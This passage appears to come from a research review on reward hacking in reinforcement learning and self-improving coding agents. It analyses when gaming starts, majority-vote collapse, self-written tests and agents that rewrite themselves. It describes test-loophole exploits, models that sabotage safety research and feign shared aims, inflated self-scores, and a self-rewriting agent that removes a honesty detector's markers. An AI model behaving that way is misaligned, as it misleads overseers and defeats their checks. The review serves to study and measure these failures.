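The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the onset for the larger one under eight combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, they also used five real runs of the larger model to predict another five runs with identical settings, which gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Onset evidently varies so much between runs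 that five are not enough to estimate it precisely, and a single run provides very little information about it.

The average makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because both have an error of exactly zero for the setting with the lowest learning rate. Those runs probably never reached the threshold, so all of them were assigned their last step as the onset. Without that setting, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so the simulator still does much better. However, it needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems with the same loophole, which limits its use.

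Deng and colleagues also used it to choose the order of the training problems. In real training runs, gaming began 96.6% later on average with the four orders they selected than with four standard ones. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before then.

### What changes before exploits become common

Researchers can also look for warning signs during the run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measure whether a model can recognise and explain an exploit before it regularly writes one. Their main experiments train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming contest problems. The reward comes from an incomplete set of tests, and the true score from a complete set.

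The incomplete tests have three loopholes. A program can return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit early with a success signal, or add a configuration file that interferes with the tests. During training, the share of attempts that pass the incomplete tests rises to 86%. The share that passes the complete tests peaks at 49% near step 100 and then falls to 12%. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models.

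At regular points in training, the researchers show the model a fixed set of programs and ask about each one. Two other language models grade the answers from 0 to 5 on three abilities:

- *Correctness self-assessment* is telling whether the program solves the problem.
- *Proxy recognition* is predicting whether the tests will accept it.
- *Exploit reasoning* is explaining how a program could pass the tests without solving the problem.

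These abilities pass the study's threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained gaming begins at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define it as a gaming rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.

The researchers combine the three abilities into one score, the share of known exploits for which the model's answers get at least 4 on every ability. This score helps predict gaming even after accounting for the current gaming rate. Among versions of the model that gamed less than 5% of the time, those with a high score reached an average gaming rate of 37% 20 steps later, while those with a low score reached 5%.

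A high score doesn't show an intention to cheat, since a good code reviewer would also recognise these exploits. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests at step 180, the gaming rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed above 0.7. The score may have stayed high because training stopped the model from using the exploits without removing its ability to identify them.

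When the researchers restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. They take this as a sign that the model had retained its knowledge of the loopholes. But about 3% of its attempts were still exploits, which could also explain the fast return, since the feedback in the opening example can turn a rate that low into a high one within ten steps. To test between these explanations, they could start another model with the same 3% gaming rate but a low score and compare how quickly gaming spreads.

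Closing only some of the loopholes was less effective. After the researchers closed two of the three at step 180, the model shifted to the remaining one, and its exploit rate reached between 49% and 61% within 60 steps. A drop in one known exploit may therefore mean only that training has moved the model to another.

### Whether learned gaming spreads

An exploit learned in training can also change how a model behaves outside the task. Beigi and colleagues asked each saved version of their model general questions unrelated to programming. Versions with higher scores on the three abilities gave misaligned answers more often, and the score explained 77% of the variation. Both rise during training, so a shared trend could produce much of this relationship. The score rose about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did, which makes it useful as a warning but doesn't prove that it caused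 the misalignment.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports broader effects in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers first trained a model on text in which 1% was documents describing ways to cheat, then applied reinforcement learning in environments where those methods worked. After learning to game the tests, the model also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

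The experiment can't show how long an ordinary run would take to find the exploits, because the documents had taught them in advance. The same exploit also seems to do less damage elsewhere when developers give the model permission to use it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that telling the model that gaming was acceptable almost eliminated the blatant misalignment.

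Anthropic researchers published further work on reward gaming, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in August 2026. Deng and colleagues cite it as evidence that gaming in training may lead to harmful actions after deployment.

### When more training makes little difference

Gaming doesn't always increase with further training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same kind of test-replacement loophole. They count a run as gaming if exploits outnumber correct answers or if correct answers almost disappear. On their hardest problems, 20% of which the model could initially solve, all ten runs met this definition within 400 steps. On an easier set, 49% of which it could initially solve, only six did. Gaming also began about 70 steps later on average with easier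 problems.

To check whether easier problems had merely delayed gaming, Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to 800 steps. The gaming rate and the share of problems solved barely changed in any run. Six of the ten runs had been affected by step 400. If the hazard (the chance per step that an unaffected run starts gaming) had been constant, it would have been about 0.23%, and the other four runs would have had only about a 3% chance of all remaining unaffected for another 400 steps. This suggests that the hazard had fallen, although ten runs of one model are a small sample. A learning rate that falls towards zero, as in the runs of Deng and colleagues, can also produce a plateau, because late updates barely change the model.

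The absence of gaming at step 400 is much less reassuring in other settings. Both of Wang and colleagues' self-praise runs would have passed a check at that point, but the shortcut took hold 60 to 78 steps later. The two kinds of task differ in how often the model encounters the exploit early in training and how much reward it can earn without it, so 400 steps can be enough to check for gaming in one but not the other.

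The results of Wong and colleagues can also be reconciled with the earlier onset that Deng and colleagues found when easy problems came first. Wong's team made the whole training set easier, so honest solutions could keep competing with the exploit until the end of the run. Putting easy problems first moves the hard ones to later in the run, when honest solutions compete least well with the exploit.

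Gaming is therefore most likely to grow when a model finds a reliable exploit for problems where it seldom earns reward honestly. It can rebound if early exploits fail but the model can find a better version, or if developers reopen a loophole after a period of honest training. It can level off at a low rate when honest solutions keep earning enough reward.

Gaming can also level off at a high rate. Once 15 of 16 attempts succeed through the exploit, each of those 15 has an advantage of only 0.26, and when all 16 succeed the advantage is zero. In the main experiment of Beigi and colleagues, gaming levelled off near 65%, perhaps because many of the remaining attempts already passed the incomplete tests by solving part of the problem. Those attempts earned about as much reward as exploits, so training would have done little to replace them with exploits. This balance depends on the tests staying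 fixed, but the reward can shift when it comes from a model's own votes.

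## Loops in which the agent supplies its own grade

A fixed test suite always gives the same program the same score, so developers can compare scores from different steps. They lose that comparison when the agent also writes the tests, or when a model earns reward for agreeing with itself. Let V(π, T) be the score that tests T give program π. If the agent replaces both the program and the tests, the score changes by

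V(π′, T′) − V(π, T) = [V(π′, T) − V(π, T)] + [V(π′, T′) − V(π′, T)]

The first bracket is the new program's gain on the old tests, and the second is the effect of changing the tests. Suppose an agent's program passes 12 of 20 tests. The agent rewrites the program and replaces the tests with 20 new ones. The new program passes 18 of the new tests but would pass only 10 of the old ones. The score rises from 60% to 90% because changing the tests adds 40 points, while rewriting the program takes away 10.

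An agent can raise its own grade without getting better at the task. It can make its answers agree more often, make its tests easier, or repeat the same mistake in the program and the tests. The last can happen without any attempt to cheat. If an agent misreads a date format in the specification, it will probably write a program and a test that both use the wrong format, and the test will pass.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) is an early study of such a loop. One language model wrote essays, graded them under a different prompt, and revised them using its own feedback. Human readers graded the essays by the same criteria, which gave the researchers a true score to compare with the model's own. The model's weights stayed fixed, whereas more recent experiments use a model's own grades to train it.

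### Rewarding the commonest answer

*Majority-vote training* teaches a model to solve problems without an answer key. At each training step, the model answers every question several times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Attempts that gave this answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The next step takes a new vote with the updated model, so the answer that counts as correct can change during training.

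The method can work because a vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts over many wrong answers. With enough attempts, the right answer nearly always wins the vote. If each update doubles the odds that the model gives the winning answer, five updates raise its accuracy on this question from 40% to 96%.

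But the same thing happens when the most common answer is wrong. If a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, five doublings of the wrong answer's odds raise the average reward from 40% to 96% while accuracy falls from 35% to about 3%. The proxy gap grows from 5 points to 93. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this process as a race between the leading answers and proposes a way to predict before training which questions are still open.

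A model graded by majority vote over its own answers can earn full reward by solving every question or by giving the same answer to all of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of answering "0" to every maths problem. Both strategies earn the same reward, so the result depends on which one the model learns more easily.

### How accuracy doubled and then collapsed

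Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw a model go from one strategy to the other. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. The held-out score was the average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a comparison run trained on the true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the starting model's accuracy, then collapsed while the comparison run kept improving. The model's reward from its own votes jumped at about the time of the collapse. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

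One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy peaked before the model had seen every problem once. Repeated practice on the same problems therefore can't explain the decline. Another experiment suggests that the cause is the vote changing during training. Shafayat and colleagues collected the starting model's votes before training and used them as a fixed answer key. Some of those answers were presumably wrong, but training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy. With a fixed key, the model can no longer earn full reward by answering "1" to everything.

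Easier problems also delayed the collapse. With only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up through three passes, which take about as many steps as one pass through the full collection. With a set of 12,000 easier problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or at least 1,500 steps. The researchers warn that the easiest third might also lead to collapse in a longer run.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on physics, chemistry and biology questions. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

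In two attempts from step 846, the model could still solve the problem but had learned to report a different answer. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model's working contained the correct formula. It gave "0" as the final answer to both and received the full reward of 1.0, because all its other attempts also ended in "0".

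Accuracy after such a collapse can be close to chance. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a model that favoured the same letter on every multiple-choice question and scored 12%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

The outcome also depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues found that only a maths-specialised Qwen model improved with majority voting and stayed stable. They also tested fixed answer keys, replacing some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. A fixed key that was mostly wrong could therefore be safer than a majority vote that changed as the model did, although the two experiments used different numbers of questions.

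### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training initially works almost as well as training on true answers, even though wrong votes should reinforce wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how updates combine. Each update adds up the changes computed from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In the paper's measurements, a question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many other wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

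Suppose a batch of questions pushes the weights 400 units in a useful direction, and 100 wrong votes each add an error of 3 units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total is about 3 × √100 = 30 units. If they all point the same way, the total is 300. Doubling the batch reduces the error from 7.5% to 5.3% of the useful push when the errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 75% when they all point the same way.

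Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating each update twice from the same attempts, once with the vote as the answer key and once with the true answers. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers corrected for that variation:

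c = X / √(Y × Z)

X is the cosine between a vote-based update and a true-answer update from different questions, Y is the cosine between two true-answer updates, and Z is the cosine between two vote-based updates. Across five models, c was between 0.997 and 1.013, so the two kinds of update had the same average direction within measurement error.

They then deliberately marked some attempts wrongly, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct attempts and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, c was as follows:

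| Attempts marked wrongly | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. Random mistakes left the direction intact, but the length rule eventually reversed it, even though the number of mistakes was about the same.

These comparisons leave out the questions that a model gets wrong on every attempt. On those questions, training on true answers has no correct attempt to reinforce, while majority voting can still reward a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, only 164 of 256 questions were usable, because the attempts on the rest were all right or all wrong. A hard collection such as DAPO may contain many questions that the model always gets wrong, so the two updates could differ more in practice than c suggests.

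The team also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward and tested it on 500 held-out maths problems. Training on majority votes raised single-attempt accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts only from 74.7% to 77.2%, whereas training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training had mainly taught the model to give in a single attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

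The proxy gap on the training problems also widened from 9 points to 15, while it stayed between 9 and 10 points in the run with true answers. Each update can therefore point in almost the right direction even as the reward increasingly overstates accuracy.

Errors from successive steps could still build up. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than the 0.540 expected from errors in random directions. The useful signal, measured by the true-answer updates, grew faster, with a power of 0.762. Doubling the number of steps would therefore multiply the error by about 1.5 and the signal by about 1.7. If those rates continued, the error would shrink relative to the signal, and the model would not collapse.

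A collapse probably requires wrong votes to start agreeing across questions. Answering "1" to every problem is an extreme case, because every wrong vote then pushes the model towards the same answer. The 20-step run may have been too short to reach that stage. It covered 5,120 questions, while accuracy in the run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ. But the 20-step model's outputs had already become much more random after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not study what happened next.

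The two teams also disagree about fixed votes, which come from the starting model. Wilson and colleagues found that these votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced much less of the useful update. In the longer DAPO experiment, fixed votes led to similar accuracy without the collapse. The current model's votes may help more at first but become more dangerous later.

### Programs and tests by the same agent

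An agent that writes its own tests has even more control over its grade. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a weak program for playing an Atari game and a few tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the agent read the earlier results and edited both the program and the tests. The unprotected runs had no outside check on these edits.

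The researchers measured the real score by running the final program in games that the agent never saw. These games also behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. All 35 combinations of seven models and five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1. In 15 of them, the program played worse than random. The table gives average game scores for five of the models, with self-scores in brackets:

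| Player | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 1.7 | 148.0 |
| Human | 14.6 | 30.5 | 1,668.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −21.0 (0.91) | 9.0 (0.94) | 310.0 (0.96) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −16.2 (0.90) | 7.9 (0.91) | 282.3 (0.86) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −21.0 (0.92) | 0.0 (0.92) | 0.0 (0.95) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | −21.0 (0.96) | 19.1 (1.00) | 270.0 (0.96) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.0 (1.00) | 7.4 (1.00) | 271.8 (1.00) |

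GPT-5.5 wrote a program to play Pong that lost every point, for the lowest possible score of −21, and still gave the program a perfect self-score.

Some of the failures may be due to the altered games. Even an honest, careful agent could not have tested for the repeated actions if it didn't know about them. Game scores and self-scores are on different scales, so the proxy gap can't be measured in points. Still, a program that plays worse than random has clearly failed, and the self-scores did not reveal this.

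Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, and the agent's tests still pass in both. In a *failure to discover*, the agent never finds a good strategy. In a *failure to retain*, it finds one and later overwrites it. They report that weaker models tended to damage strategies they had already found, whereas stronger models were more stable but still misjudged how their programs would perform in the hidden games.

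The figures don't fit this division well. In a smaller Breakout comparison, GPT-5.5's programs ended with an average score of 7.5, which was 9.5 points below their peak, a loss of more than half. DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished 5.8 points below a peak of 18.0, a loss of about a third. More capable models may be better at finding strategies, but this comparison gives little reason to expect them to retain those strategies.

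This can happen even when agents don't make their tests visibly easier. In another Breakout experiment, the researchers allowed only changes that strengthened the tests, and four of six models did worse on average than without the rule. A stricter test can still examine the wrong situations, or rest on the same mistaken assumption as the program about how the ball moves.

### A bad measure or a worsening one

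A self-score can be wrong from the first round, or it can start out useful and become less so. Suppose an agent's Pong tests check only that the paddle moves. A program that loses every point can pass them in round 10 just as it could in round 1. With majority voting on DAPO, by contrast, agreement was a useful guide to correctness at first but stopped being one later. *Co-rewarding* (2025) directly reports that an ordinary majority vote became much less accurate as training with it continued.

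The Atari results are harder to classify. In one Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of the agent's tests throughout. The tests failed to detect these large changes in quality. But they may have been just as uninformative at the start, and the real score did not fall steadily with more rounds.

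Researchers could check whether the tests got worse by saving every version of the program and the tests. They could then run each round's tests on the same set of saved programs and compare the results with the real scores. If round 10's tests ranked the programs less accurately than round 1's, the tests had got worse. If both ranked them equally badly, the tests were poor from the beginning.

The answer would affect whether a developer should stop early. Stopping early can preserve the gains when a measure works at first and then deteriorates, as it would have in the DAPO run. It is much less useful when the tests never identified good programs, because the developer has no reliable way to tell which round was best.

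### The limit on self-checking

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any rule can accept or reject edits using only evidence that the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting an edit that does no harm, and β the chance of accepting one that makes the program worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how different the evidence looks for harmless and harmful edits. It is the largest difference between how likely a harmless edit and a harmful edit are to produce the same observable result. If the two kinds of edit always produce different results, TV is 1 and a rule can tell them apart without error. If they produce the same results equally often, TV is 0.

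A rule accepts harmless edits with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Acceptance depends only on the visible evidence, so these probabilities can differ by at most TV. Therefore 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the limit above.

Suppose the only evidence is whether an edit passes all of the agent's tests, and 95% of harmless edits and 85% of harmful edits pass. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results for harmless and harmful edits is 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every edit that passes reaches this minimum, because it rejects 5% of harmless edits (α) and accepts 85% of harmful ones (β). A more cautious rule that accepts only half of the passing edits, chosen at random, reduces β to 42.5% but raises α to 52.5%.

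Weak tests do more harm in a longer run, even if they never get worse. If an agent proposes three harmful edits over ten rounds, and the tests have an independent 15% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of rejecting all three is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The developer would almost certainly accept at least one.

Self-written tests can still be useful under the theorem. If 95% of harmless edits passed but only 5% of harmful ones did, the two error rates could sum to as little as 10%. Guo and colleagues don't estimate TV for their Atari runs, so we can't use the theorem to determine how much of the failure was unavoidable and how much came from poor use of the available evidence.

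Majority voting after a collapse is an extreme case. If every attempt at every question ends in "1", agreement is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong, so TV is 0 and a rule that relies only on agreement can't tell right answers from wrong ones. More votes from the same model would not help, because they would also be "1". A developer needs evidence from outside the loop, such as true answers to a few questions or the sealed acceptance test that Guo and colleagues tried in the Atari games.

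## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that rewrites itself could pass a tendency to game its reward proxy to every later version, because each rewrite starts from the last accepted version. The best-measured example of such an agent is AIDE², Weco AI's two-loop system, but in its main run gaming became less common from one generation to the next.

The inner agent improves a program, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars, and then submits one version of its own choosing. The software scores that program on private data, and the agent's grade is the average private score over all T tasks:

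g(agent) = (1/T) × Σ (private score of its program on task t)

The outer agent reads the earlier inner agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The loop keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. Srikanth and colleagues used tasks from machine learning, contest-style algorithm design and the design of agent software. Every inner agent had the same budget, so a rewrite couldn't get a higher grade by using a larger one.

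In the eight-day main run, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

Part of the rise is probably luck, because the loop keeps the highest of many noisy grades. If all 100 agents were equally good and each grade had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 (an invented figure), the best grade would still be about 0.025 above the average, which is a third of the reported gain.

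The fifth and seventh generations both beat the starting agent on four benchmarks that played no part in selection, which shows that much of the gain was real. Between those two generations, however, only one benchmark clearly improved, a set of programming contests where the average rose from 1,713 to 1,790. The other three changed by less than their measurement error. The later rewrites may have been fitting the private grade more than improving the agent, or further gains may have been harder to find.

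### A falling gaming rate

Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming on GPU kernels, a type of task that the outer loop had never used. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation, and the team then inserted them into training runs for three kinds of model. This produced 38 pairs of a kernel and a training context. A pair counts as gaming if the kernel is more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and either crashes in training or keeps less than half of its speed-up there.

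The reported percentages correspond to the following counts. The intervals treat the pairs as independent:

| Agent | Pairs with gaming | Gaming rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 of 38 | 55% | 40–70% |
| Fifth generation | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26–55% |
| Seventh generation | 12 of 38 | 32% | 19–47% |
| Human-engineered agent | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26–55% |

This is consistent with *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Weco's earlier kernel study, in which gaming rose between steps 10 and 100 of a search. The table compares different agents at the same run length, 20 search steps. Gaming could therefore increase with search steps and still decrease with generations. For example, it could rise from 20% at step 5 to 55% at step 20 for the starting agent, and from 10% to 32% over the same steps for the seventh generation.

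The two loops of AIDE² also select on different evidence. The outer loop uses private data, so an inner agent that games the public score tends to lose. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. Some of those disagreements between public and private scores must be noise, but a loop that selected on public scores would have accepted some rewrites that this one rejected. Srikanth and colleagues didn't run such a loop, so nobody knows whether it would have led to more gaming.

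The test limited searches to 20 steps. Later generations write much shorter prompts, which cost less, so they can fit more search steps into the same budget. If a developer ran the seventh generation with a dollar limit instead, its searches might run longer than 20 steps and its gaming rate might exceed 32%.

### How much 38 pairs can show

The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine pairs. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, by an exact test. The evidence for each separate step is weaker. The drop from 55% to 39% has an interval of −6 to 38 points, and the drop from 39% to 32% is only three pairs.

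All the agents faced the same 38 pairs, so a better test would look at which pairs changed, but the paper gives only the totals. If nine pairs stopped being gamed and none started, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If 15 stopped and six started, the net change would be the same, but the probability would be about 8%.

The pairs may also overlap, because the same type of kernel can appear in more than one training context and one exploit could then count twice. If the 38 pairs contained only as much information as 19 independent ones, the interval for the overall fall would widen to between −7 and 54 points.

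The larger problem is that the table covers a single line of descent, and more pairs would not fix that. The team didn't report gaming rates for the agents from its other two runs. A chance rewrite early in the main run could have reduced gaming in every later generation, and gaming might have increased in another run.

As in the earlier kernel study, the rate also depends on how many kernels an agent speeds up in isolation. For example, the starting agent might have sped up 30 kernels in isolation, with 21 of those speed-ups failing in training, and the seventh generation might have sped up 17, with 12 failing. The rates would then be 55% and 32%, as reported, but about 70% of each agent's speed-ups in isolation would be false. The seventh generation did better on other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the rate fell only because it sped up fewer kernels, but the paper doesn't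 report the counts needed to rule this out.

The labelling rule may also count useful kernels as gaming, as the earlier study's rule could. If the training speed-up refers to the whole training loop, a kernel made twice as fast passes only if it takes up at least two thirds of training time.

### What the rewrites changed

Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which rewrites reduced gaming. The seventh generation differs from the starting agent in several ways that could have reduced it.

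The most direct possible explanation is an instruction in every code-writing prompt to prefer robust, general approaches, with a reminder that private data will determine the score. If this accounts for the fall, a developer could get the same benefit by adding one paragraph to the original agent, without eight days of self-improvement. To test this inexpensively, a developer could add the instruction to the starting agent, remove it from the seventh generation, and run both on the 38 pairs again. The effect might also depend on the model expecting a hidden check. If so, it could weaken in a deployment without one.

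The starting agent's prompts included the code and output of every earlier candidate, while the seventh generation's prompts include a short summary of the original program and recent candidates. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw an accepted cheat were far more likely to cheat, so hiding old candidates might reduce copying. The starting agent also always built on its highest-scoring program, while the seventh generation divides its effort among five strategies. That could prevent nearly all later programs from being built on an early exploit.

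The outer agent added a rule that looks like a defence against gaming but had no effect. The rule penalises candidates that score far from the median of the top candidates, apparently to avoid lucky results. But the penalty never reverses the candidates' order. If a candidate is 10 points above the median and loses half of that as a penalty, it is still 5 points above. When the team replayed the rule over its held-out runs, the rule had not changed any choices.

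### Repairing a scorer and disabling a detector

Another rewrite changed the evaluation. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on all test cases whenever any case failed. The seventh generation includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair seems legitimate, but it also raises the agent's grade without improving its programs. If the benchmark had 20 tasks and the patch raised the average score on one of them from 0.4 to 0.8, the overall grade would rise by 0.02, more than a quarter of the gain over the whole run. Grades from before and after the patch would not be fully comparable. The patch also shows that the agent's code was not fully separated from the private evaluation, so a less helpful patch might have affected the grades too.

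*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own software, while the underlying language model stays unchanged. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so this version tests each new agent on a coding benchmark instead. It keeps an archive of every agent that runs and can still edit code, and chooses which agents to modify next from the whole archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

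In a separate test, according to The Decoder, the system learned to flag when an agent falsely claimed to have run unit tests. It then sometimes removed the markers that the detection relied on. Removing them hides false claims from the detector without stopping the agent from making them.

A small edit to the evaluation code can raise a score by removing a detector or by repairing the scorer, and somebody has to read the edit to tell which happened. The Darwin Gödel Machine episodes show that a self-rewriting agent can disable a check on its own honesty, but without a rate for each generation, they don't show whether the behaviour grew more common as the run continued. Inheritance is a particular concern because the archive keeps even low-scoring agents available as parents, so an exploit can reappear in a descendant many iterations later.

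### Whether a better agent is a better improver

Gaming could compound across generations if an agent that games its tasks also writes successors that game more. The main AIDE² run couldn't show this, because the improved agents never took over the outer loop, which proposes the rewrites. Weco's human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

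The team did try putting an improved agent in charge, which it calls an ignition test. The fifth generation served as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-engineered agent in three others. All six runs started with the same inner agent for the outer agent to rewrite. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the fifth generation in charge and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. Grades came close to their final level after about 20 steps with the fifth generation and about 40 with the human-engineered agent, but the runs varied too much for the team to claim that the fifth generation was faster. The team reports no gaming rates for these runs, although they are the ones in which an improver's own habits could have influenced its successors.

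Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine. A version in which the original agent wrote every modification improved less than the one in which modified agents wrote their own successors. This is better evidence that self-improvement can build on itself, but they compared benchmark scores, not gaming.

### The agent that does not change

Before crediting a rewrite with any change in behaviour, researchers need to know how much the results vary when nobody rewrites anything. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, measured this by scoring an unchanged agent four times on the same 40 hidden coding tasks. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds, using DeepSeek V4 Pro:

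| Seed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% | −7.5 points |
| 43 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | −2.5 points |
| 44 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% | −10.0 points |

Without this control, a researcher could easily report that the agent got worse as the run got longer. For two of the seeds, the unchanged agent also failed, in the last round, 8 of the 26 tasks it had solved in the round before. In a self-rewriting agent, the same result would look as if a rewrite had destroyed earlier skills.

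Li and colleagues then let agents revise their own instructions over three rounds, and subtracted the unchanged agent's result:

excess = change in the revised agent − change in the unchanged agent

An improvement counts only if it is larger than the range of the unchanged agent's four scores for the same seed. Seven of nine combinations of method and seed passed with DeepSeek, but only three passed in total with two other models. No method passed for every seed of every model.

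Even this rule is lenient. One of the nine DeepSeek runs had an excess of 10 points although the agent never accepted a revision, so the comparison was between two unchanged agents. The excess combines four noisy scores, and if their errors are independent and equally large, a method that does nothing will pass roughly one time in six. Seven passes out of nine is still more than chance would usually produce, but the three methods share one control for each seed. The scores of all three DeepSeek controls happened to fall, which raised the excess of every method compared with them.

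AIDE² would benefit from the same control, which would mean running the starting agent on the 38 kernel pairs several more times. If its gaming rate varied between 40% and 55%, most of the drop to 39% could be noise, but if it stayed within a few points of 55%, the drop would be much more convincing.

### Other records of scores by iteration

To see whether the proxy gap grows with successive rewrites, researchers need both the visible and the held-out score at each iteration. Two other recent studies record only some of these scores.

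In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve an agent's software over up to 20 iterations. The models could see results on 160 validation tasks, while a separate held-out set of 448 tasks measured only the final version. The results therefore don't show how the held-out score changed across iterations, but they put a lower limit on the final gap between the validation and held-out scores. The paper reports the best validation score so far, averaged over all iterations. Because the best score so far can't fall, its final value must be at least as high as this average. For all nine models, the average is above the final held-out score, by 0.3 to 7.8 points.

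Those differences may have causes other than gaming. The validation tasks may have been slightly easier from the start, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The final version also wasn't always the best.

Huang and colleagues believe that models often find a good design early and then make harmful changes, but a best-so-far score can't show a decline. Their results suggest that longer runs can help, since held-out scores for the two models they tested rose as the limit increased from 10 iterations to 15 and then 20. They ran each experiment only once.

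*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) compared agents given different instructions. The agents worked for 15 iterations on six coding tasks, with ten runs for each set of instructions. They improved a program and its tools, but not their own software. The paper's graphs show the held-out score after every iteration, but not the visible score that the agents were trying to raise. The agents received visible scores throughout, so plotting them too would show the proxy gap at each iteration, averaged over ten runs.

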